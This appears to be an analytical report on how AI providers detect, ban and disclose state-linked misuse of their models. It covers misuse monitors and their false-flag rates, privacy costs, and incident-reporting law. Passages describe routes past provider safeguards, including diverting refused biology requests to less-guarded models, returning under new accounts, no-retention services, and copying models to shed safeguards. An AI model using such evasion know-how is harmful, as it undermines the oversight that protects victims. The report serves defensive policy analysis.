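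Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which are state-linked, and its detector flags 90 percent of the state-linked accounts and 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag 90 state-linked accounts and about 10,000 others, so only about 0.9 percent of the flagged accounts would be state-linked.

A second check could remove most of the false flags. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. It would leave 81 state-linked accounts and about 100 others, so about 45 percent of the accounts still flagged would be state-linked. The provider would miss 19 state-linked accounts instead of 10, but its investigators would have about 180 accounts to examine instead of 10,000.

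The two checks are independent if an honest user whom the detector wrongly flags is no more likely than any other honest user to fail the second check. In practice, wrongly flagged users would often be more likely to fail it. A detector might flag penetration testers because their commands resemble an attack, and a second model reading the same commands would probably make the same mistake. If the second check kept half of the false flags, about 5,000 would remain, and under 2 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

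A useful second check needs evidence that the first check did not use. For a penetration tester, this could be confirmation from the company whose network they are testing. Running another model on the same conversation is cheaper but may add very little.

The monitors in published research wrongly flag far more than 0.1 percent of harmless activity. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, but its threshold allowed it to flag up to 5 percent of harmless sessions. Isak and Dressman's published results are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios in which Magnet wrongly flagged six of the harmless ones, or about 3.6 percent. About 95 percent of its flags in that test were correct. At the same error rates,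 it would flag more than 350,000 harmless accounts in the invented example to find 75 state-linked ones, and only about 0.02 percent of its flags would be correct.

Such monitors can still be useful, since a provider can set a stricter threshold or use them only on accounts it already has some reason to suspect. But tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless users are a poor guide to how many of a detector's flags would be right in practice. Even the harder test by Brown and colleagues had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the invented provider has about 100,000 harmless accounts for each state-linked one.

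### How investigators found the real cases

Anthropic has found cases through its own systems and through tips. In one case, GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic described the operation as directed by the Russian state. It found the account after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner and whose reporting also confirmed who was involved. Anthropic did not say whether its own systems had flagged the account before the tip, although the operation produced content every day.

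Another tip came from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return to its service. The tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan political influence operation, GTG-54004, which had no known government link.

The table shows what Anthropic disclosed about how it found some of the main state-linked or possibly state-linked cases and how long they ran.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
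| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Sustained activity triggered detection | No start date given |
| GTG-04001, Russian influence | Outside tip | Not given |
| GTG-84002, UAE influence | Internal investigation | Hundreds of sessions |
| GTG-87001, Yemeni missiles | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Not given |
| GTG-27005, Russian drones | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest |
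| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking hackers | Not stated | At least a month |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not stated | Not given |

"Internal investigation" could mean that a classifier flagged one message, that an analyst searched for missile terms or that a previous case led to a new one, so readers can learn little from the phrase about which methods work. The record may also make the provider's own systems look more effective than they are, since a company cannot report operations that nobody noticed.

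Anthropic reported that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research at a military institute. The block stopped only that request, but it led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to American models.

Investigators can also search past activity. Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. A search like this can find users who never triggered a filter, but because it selects people by employer, it also brings many harmless users under review.

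The amount of data in these cases is an obstacle. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the records of GTG-1002. Claude had made errors during the campaign, so they presumably had to check its analysis.

If Anthropic banned the GTG-27005 team in August, the team's drone project had run for about three months. The team had created its accounts months before the project began, and eight of the nine accounts never did any weapons work. An account's clean history was therefore weak evidence that its owner was harmless.

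For most cases, outsiders cannot tell how quickly Anthropic reacted. It would help if providers published the dates when the activity started, when a system or person first flagged it, and when they closed the accounts. A long gap before the first flag would suggest weak detection, while a long gap after it would suggest that the company had too few investigators or was waiting to learn more.

Outsiders may be able to give providers more precise leads in future. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an unknown agent by planting a marker in something it will read. The provider then searches the sessions active at that time for the marker. The search covers only a short period of records, but the method requires the provider to cooperate and the victim to notice the agent while it is still working.

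### What providers cannot see

When a provider does not keep a customer's data, a classifier can still check a request as it arrives, but nobody can read it later. The platform for life scientists used a service with no data retention to hide what its users were doing. Its developers also used Claude through other accounts without this protection, and discussed their customers there. If they had been more careful, Anthropic would probably have learned much less.

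Even ordinary retention periods can be shorter than a long project. The default for Anthropic's Mythos models is 30 days, and the Russian drone project may have run for about three times as long. A provider could keep summaries or flags for longer than the full text, but it would have to decide early what might matter later.

Providers may know less about who is making a request, and have fewer records to search, when companies buy access to a model through a reseller or a partner such as a cloud service, which has its own relationship with the customer. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the life-science platform, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners that retained no data.

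Unauthorised resellers also make summaries less useful. The reseller with more than a dozen customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A summary of that account would describe a mixture of unrelated projects. Stolen API keys have a similar effect.

A provider can't see work done outside its service, such as when a user saves a finished program and runs it later without the agent. The user in GTG-17002, the Chinese air-defence case, also ran a model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it. The missile group in Yemen had built simulation software that worked offline. In both cases, Anthropic could see some of the development but not how the users later applied the results.

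A provider's records also cover only the requests sent to its own services. The life-science platform sent a competitor's model sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. In Anthropic's records, the user's requests would appear to have become less suspicious, when the most suspicious ones were going elsewhere. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing findings, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, but they first need to recognise that they are looking at the same user.

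### The privacy cost

To find a state-linked user this way, a provider has to examine the work of many people who have done nothing wrong. Coding sessions can be especially sensitive because an agent reads whole files, including other people's data. Among the requests that Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude, one engineer's sessions contained internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. Anthropic learned this by investigating the sessions, so its staff or software must have read at least some of that material.

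According to Sumers and colleagues, Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the summarising system. Software processes the conversations first, and people check the exchanges behind a worrying report. This is much less intrusive than having employees browse customers' conversations. But the software still processes all the activity it monitors, and customers have to trust the company to enforce its own rules.

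Anthropic's Clio system intrudes less on individuals because it summarises and groups conversations from many users to show broad patterns of use. This kind of analysis can guide an investigation. For example, it could show that many people were building systems to track phone locations, but an investigator would still need to examine individual accounts to learn which of those people worked for a security service.

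Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat false flags as both an ethical and a technical problem. In the invented example, investigators who relied on the first detector alone would read the work of about 10,000 innocent customers. Adding the independent second check reduces this to about 100. But that check needs different evidence, which might include payment records or a longer history of the user's work, so the provider may have to collect more data about every customer so that investigators can read the work of fewer.

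The loss of privacy is also uneven, because a search that begins with institutions in adversarial states will mostly affect scientists and programmers from a few countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers in its biology cases because it did not claim that they meant harm and thought that naming them could put them in danger. This protected them from public exposure, but investigators still read their work.

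Account-level monitoring is easiest to defend when a closer look is prompted by suspicious behaviour, not just someone's nationality or employer, and when staff read only as much as they need to decide whether the account is being misused. Anthropic's published reports do not show how many harmless accounts its staff read for each state-linked user they found. Publishing that number would let customers judge the loss of privacy without revealing how the detectors work.

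## What happens after a provider finds a state-linked user?

A provider that finds a state-linked user will usually ban them, but it also has to decide how soon to act, whom to warn, and how much to tell governments, rival companies and the public. A ban cuts off known accounts from one company's models. It doesn't delete software the user has already finished, and the user may return under another name within days.

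### Ban at once or keep watching?

Acting quickly matters most when an AI agent is inside someone's network, because the provider's own model is then doing the damage. If Anthropic had spent another week watching GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude could have searched more victims' databases in that time.

But a ban also tells the operators that the provider has noticed them. They can open new accounts and change their methods before investigators have found the rest of the operation. Waiting may reveal more accounts, more victims and perhaps the client. Anthropic explained its approach most clearly when discussing the networks of fraudulent accounts that companies use to copy its models. It tries to trace these accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning them one by one.

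In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them while it spent ten days mapping the operation. This limited what each known account could do, but the first bans may have alerted the operators while their other accounts still worked. Anthropic did not say whether the operators changed their behaviour.

A provider can learn more about an operator after a first round of bans. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to American models. The operator was back within days. Anthropic reported that the later activity helped it understand its earlier findings, and it inferred that the risky virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. It did not say whether it had left any of the new accounts open on purpose.

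OpenAI also learned about a covert campaign from an account that stayed open. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user then had ChatGPT edit status reports on similar operations, which suggested that the police had run the campaign without ChatGPT's help. If OpenAI had banned the user right after the refusal, it would not have got this information. But investigators may not have been watching at the time, since they could have found the account later and read its history.

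The threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI give no general rule for how long investigators may watch a user. The right length of time probably depends on what the user is doing. A provider should stop a live intrusion as soon as it can, but watching someone write database software for a few more days may do little extra harm and could reveal the client. The provider is still helping to build the software during those days, so it should wait only if it expects to answer a specific question.

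### Closing linked accounts and updating safeguards

In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to each actor. For GTG-27005, the Russian drone team, that presumably included the eight accounts that had done only ordinary freelance work. Closing them is reasonable if the same people controlled all nine accounts, because the team could otherwise have moved the project to another one. It would be much harder to justify if the only link were a shared server, since the accounts could belong to unrelated people.

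Anthropic also tries to stop banned users from returning. It added monitoring to catch new accounts opened by GTG-27006, the Russian procurement operation, and it tracks what it calls the "digital signatures" of several Chinese groups, though it did not explain what these are. Repeated templates and instructions are likely candidates, but a group that knows this can rewrite them.

Findings from an investigation can also change what a company tests. Alongside its September 2026 report, Anthropic developed evaluations of whether models can use fragments of information to work out where people are, and whether they can engineer drones to hit a moving target. The models were making consistent progress on these simulated tasks. Such tests help the company judge which requests need stronger safeguards, though they can't detect a particular spy.

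### Warning the victims

A provider may know about a break-in before the victim does. The agents in the 2025 campaign kept notes on the passwords they had stolen and the systems they had reached, so Anthropic potentially had a much fuller record than an investigator would find on a victim's computers. A useful warning would tell the victim which passwords to change and where to look for accounts the intruders had created. Such a warning was especially important in that campaign because other teams apparently still had access to victims' networks.

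Anthropic said that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but did not explain when it would choose not to. It might withhold a warning if it could not tell whether an attack had succeeded, or if the authorities asked it to wait. In 2026, it described working with the victims of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group. Its account of the Russian group GTG-20006 does not mention direct warnings to victims, though Anthropic said in general terms that it shared intelligence from these cases with authorities and industry partners.

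People under government surveillance are harder to warn. The provider may know only a name or a social media account, and a message from an American company could put someone in China at greater risk if the police are already reading their mail. Claude helped a Chinese user select ten private citizens for "control", and Anthropic did not say whether anyone had warned them. A human rights group that the person already trusts could sometimes pass on a warning more safely, but the provider would have to share sensitive information with it.

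### What the bans did not undo

Mali's phone surveillance platform is the clearest example of software remaining in use after a ban. Anthropic acknowledged that banning the consultant had disrupted the design work but not the deployment, because the platform runs on local models. The consultant can no longer use that account to have Claude fix bugs or add features, but the ban does not help people whose calls the platform already collects.

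The missile group in Yemen had also prepared to work without Claude by building an offline simulation toolkit before the ban. The toolkit needed neither Claude nor MATLAB, a commercial program engineers use for such calculations. The group could therefore keep testing designs, but it would need another source of help with new guidance code. Anthropic said its bans in the weapons cases "shut down the whole operation", but here that can only mean the part that ran on Claude.

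The ban set the life-science platform back very little. Within weeks, its operator was developing it through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology requests to models with looser safeguards. The operator had presented this work as a way to deal with a model that refused too often, a complaint that honest developers also make.

A banned user may also keep the working methods they developed with the agent. Skills and project notes for a coding agent are often text files on the user's computer. Another model can read them, although it may follow them less well. Some harnesses also let users choose a different model, as OpenAI's Bolin said Codex does, so switching may take little more than a change of settings.

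### How much is a ban worth if a substitute is months behind?

State-linked users already use models that American providers do not control. The user in the Japanese case described Chinese police operations involving at least hundreds of staff, and the reports they gave ChatGPT referred to models that the police ran locally, especially Chinese ones. These details come from the user, but OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. The refusal may have made the campaign against the prime minister less convenient, but apparently did not prevent it.

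The malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) reported in July 2025 sent requests to an open-weight coding model on a public hosting service. The model's developer had no account to ban, but the hosting service could have cut off the hackers' access. The hackers could then have found another host or run the model on their own server, where no company would see their requests. The malware needed only simple help, so a model well behind the best ones was good enough.

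Harder tasks depend more on the quality of the model. AISI, the UK government's testing body, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If both estimates hold, the open-weight models can complete hacking tasks about 36 to 55 percent as long as those the best closed models can. Having to use an open-weight model would therefore set back a group like GTG-10007, whose agents searched for unknown flaws. It would matter much less to a police unit that wants a new interface for its case files, because models could already do that work well a year ago.

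After seven months, the closed models will have improved again, so a group that stays banned remains some months behind. This helps defenders if they use the newer models. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware and people to maintain it. A major intelligence service can easily afford this, but it may be a serious obstacle for a freelance drone team.

Copying can narrow the gap between leading models and the alternatives available to banned spies. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous hacking or biological capabilities even if few of the answers concern those subjects. The leading model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Better protection against copying therefore makes bans on spies more useful, because their alternatives improve more slowly.

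This assumes that a banned user stays out. The life-science operator was back within days, far less time than open-weight models take to catch up. When a user can return that easily, the provider's lead over open-weight models hardly matters, and the provider would gain more from getting better at detecting returning users than from banning them faster.

A successful ban also stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. If a spy moves to a model on a private server, nobody can use the provider's records to warn the next victim. This is a reason to collect the evidence that victims and other companies need before the user disappears. It is not a good reason to leave a known spy's account open indefinitely, because the provider would be helping with attacks that are sure to happen in exchange for a chance of detecting others.

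### Telling governments and other companies

Other AI companies often need to know first, because some users work with several models and banned users look for substitutes. Anthropic told affected AI companies about the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. It gave its findings on the surveillance vendor S2T to organisations that track such companies. In another case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan influence operation.

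This sharing is mostly voluntary, and outsiders can't see how well it works. In its reports, Anthropic mentions "industry partners" and "authorities" but doesn't say which ones received what, how quickly, or whether they found related accounts. A company may hesitate to give a competitor information about its customers or its own failures. Sharing also means that one investigator's mistake could lock an innocent person out of several services. A company that receives a tip should therefore check its own evidence before it bans anyone, as Anthropic did when it used outside reporting to start its review of the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic.

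Governments can match an account to classified intelligence, seize servers and warn a foreign ministry through diplomats, which a provider cannot do. After banning GTG-30005, the Iranian account that studied US naval forces, Anthropic shared intelligence with government authorities to help them disrupt the threat. That case was simple because the target was the provider's own government. A provider that finds an allied government spying on dissidents has a harder choice, since the authorities it normally deals with may be friendly with the intelligence service responsible.

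AISI tests models rather than policing users, so it needs to know how attackers use agents more than who they are. Details of a real campaign, such as how often operators intervened or which errors slowed them down, could help it build more realistic tests. Companies could share most of these details without identifying the customer.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish different kinds of evidence. Martin noted that Anthropic's September 2026 report, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI, combined in-depth analysis of several campaigns with indicators of compromise. But OpenAI's February 2026 report also describes in some detail the people behind each case, what they did and what effect it had. For one operation, probably run from China, it named the fake consulting firm that contacted US officials and policy analysts. Anyone who had received an email from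 that firm could recognise the name, but a security team would have little to search for automatically.

Google's reports can link prompts to malware found on victims' computers, so they are often the most useful of the three for connecting AI use to a known group. Anthropic gives the most information about how people and agents divided the work. OpenAI is unusually direct about the weakness of some evidence, warning in several scam cases that its main source was what the scammers had typed.

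Indicators can help a defender find an old break-in even after the attackers have moved on, because organisations often keep records of past connections. They are less reliable for stopping the next attack. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, so a published file fingerprint might soon stop matching new versions. A description of the group's methods, such as using hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests, should remain useful for longer.

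For surveillance cases, Anthropic published a different kind of clue, including the report templates and official vocabulary that Chinese users put in their prompts. A hospital or ministry can do little with these, but another AI company could look for them on its own service. The users can also read Anthropic's report and change their templates.

Publishing a server address teaches other attackers very little. A description of how a group organised its agents could teach them more. Anthropic published an outline of the process GTG-10007 used to look for flaws, along with a list of skills that various attackers had developed. Free attack frameworks already offer much of the same design, so the outline probably helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers. Publishing the wording that got past a safeguard is riskier, because anyone could copy it immediately.

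Anthropic seems to make this distinction. In its biology cases, it withheld the techniques and the names of most of the organisms. In a criminal case about fake dating apps, it published some of the operators' server details but told Apple and Google how the apps had passed their reviews. Sending the most sensitive details only to those who can fix the problem is sensible, as long as the public version has enough evidence for outsiders to check the main claims. Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 did not meet that condition because it included no public indicators.

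Companies also have a commercial reason to say less. David Agranovich, the former US official who now works at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude for the misuse without mentioning that Anthropic had found and disclosed it. According to Martin, Agranovich expected companies to stop publishing such findings unless someone gave them a reason to continue or required them to. A company that investigates thoroughly will find more misuse and may seem worse than one that barely investigates. A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage, but only if it covered the kind of misuse investigators are finding.

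### Must a provider report this misuse?

Three sets of rules require AI developers to report certain incidents to governments.

| Rules | Models covered | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
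| EU AI Act and its code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model files or loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", the only part that could readily apply to a customer's misuse.

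A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Lawful activity by the US federal government does not count.

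None of the state-linked cases disclosed so far clearly meets this definition. GTG-1002's agents carried out cyberattacks, but people approved the main stages, and nobody has reported damage on that scale. Mali's platform falls outside the definition because the list doesn't include surveillance. Helping to design a guided missile isn't on the list either, since the law names only four other types of weapon. Oddly, a hugely damaging attack that would meet the definition if an agent acted unsupervised could fall outside it if a hacker supervised the agent properly.

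California also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A police plan to detain ten dissidents would not qualify as a critical safety incident, so this requirement would not apply even if the arrests were imminent.

New York's law will probably not change much for these cases. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses definitions nearly identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that this includes the definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states keep incident reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries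 each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, so the public might learn very little even about a reportable case.

The European rules are broader. Under the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it causes, even indirectly, a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A coding agent that helps a spy has not malfunctioned, so reporting would depend on whether the misuse counts as an "incident". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the definition for other AI systems but does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk.

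The code is clearer on hacking. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), led by expert groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, if a model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly. A provider would therefore probably have to report a break-in at a European ministry through a coding agent once it knew of its model's role, but probably not a failed scan. The code is much less helpful on surveillance in Mali or Iran, because it is hard to say that a foreign security service breached obligations under EU law.

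Following the EU AI Act's Code of Practice is optional, but a provider that declines must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents (MLex, 2025), and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report, although a regulator could still investigate what went wrong.

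Reporting rules also depend on the provider noticing the misuse. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found the code much more demanding on misuse than the rest of the EU framework, but argued that many of the safeguards it relies on work better against a single harmful request than against a combination of apparently harmless tasks. A company with weak monitoring could therefore comply with a reporting deadline because it never discovers anything to report.

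Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring providers to report confirmed break-ins by state-linked customers confidentially, whatever the cost of the damage. Such a rule would cover GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, but not the Malian platform, whose builder worked for the government and did not need to break into anything.
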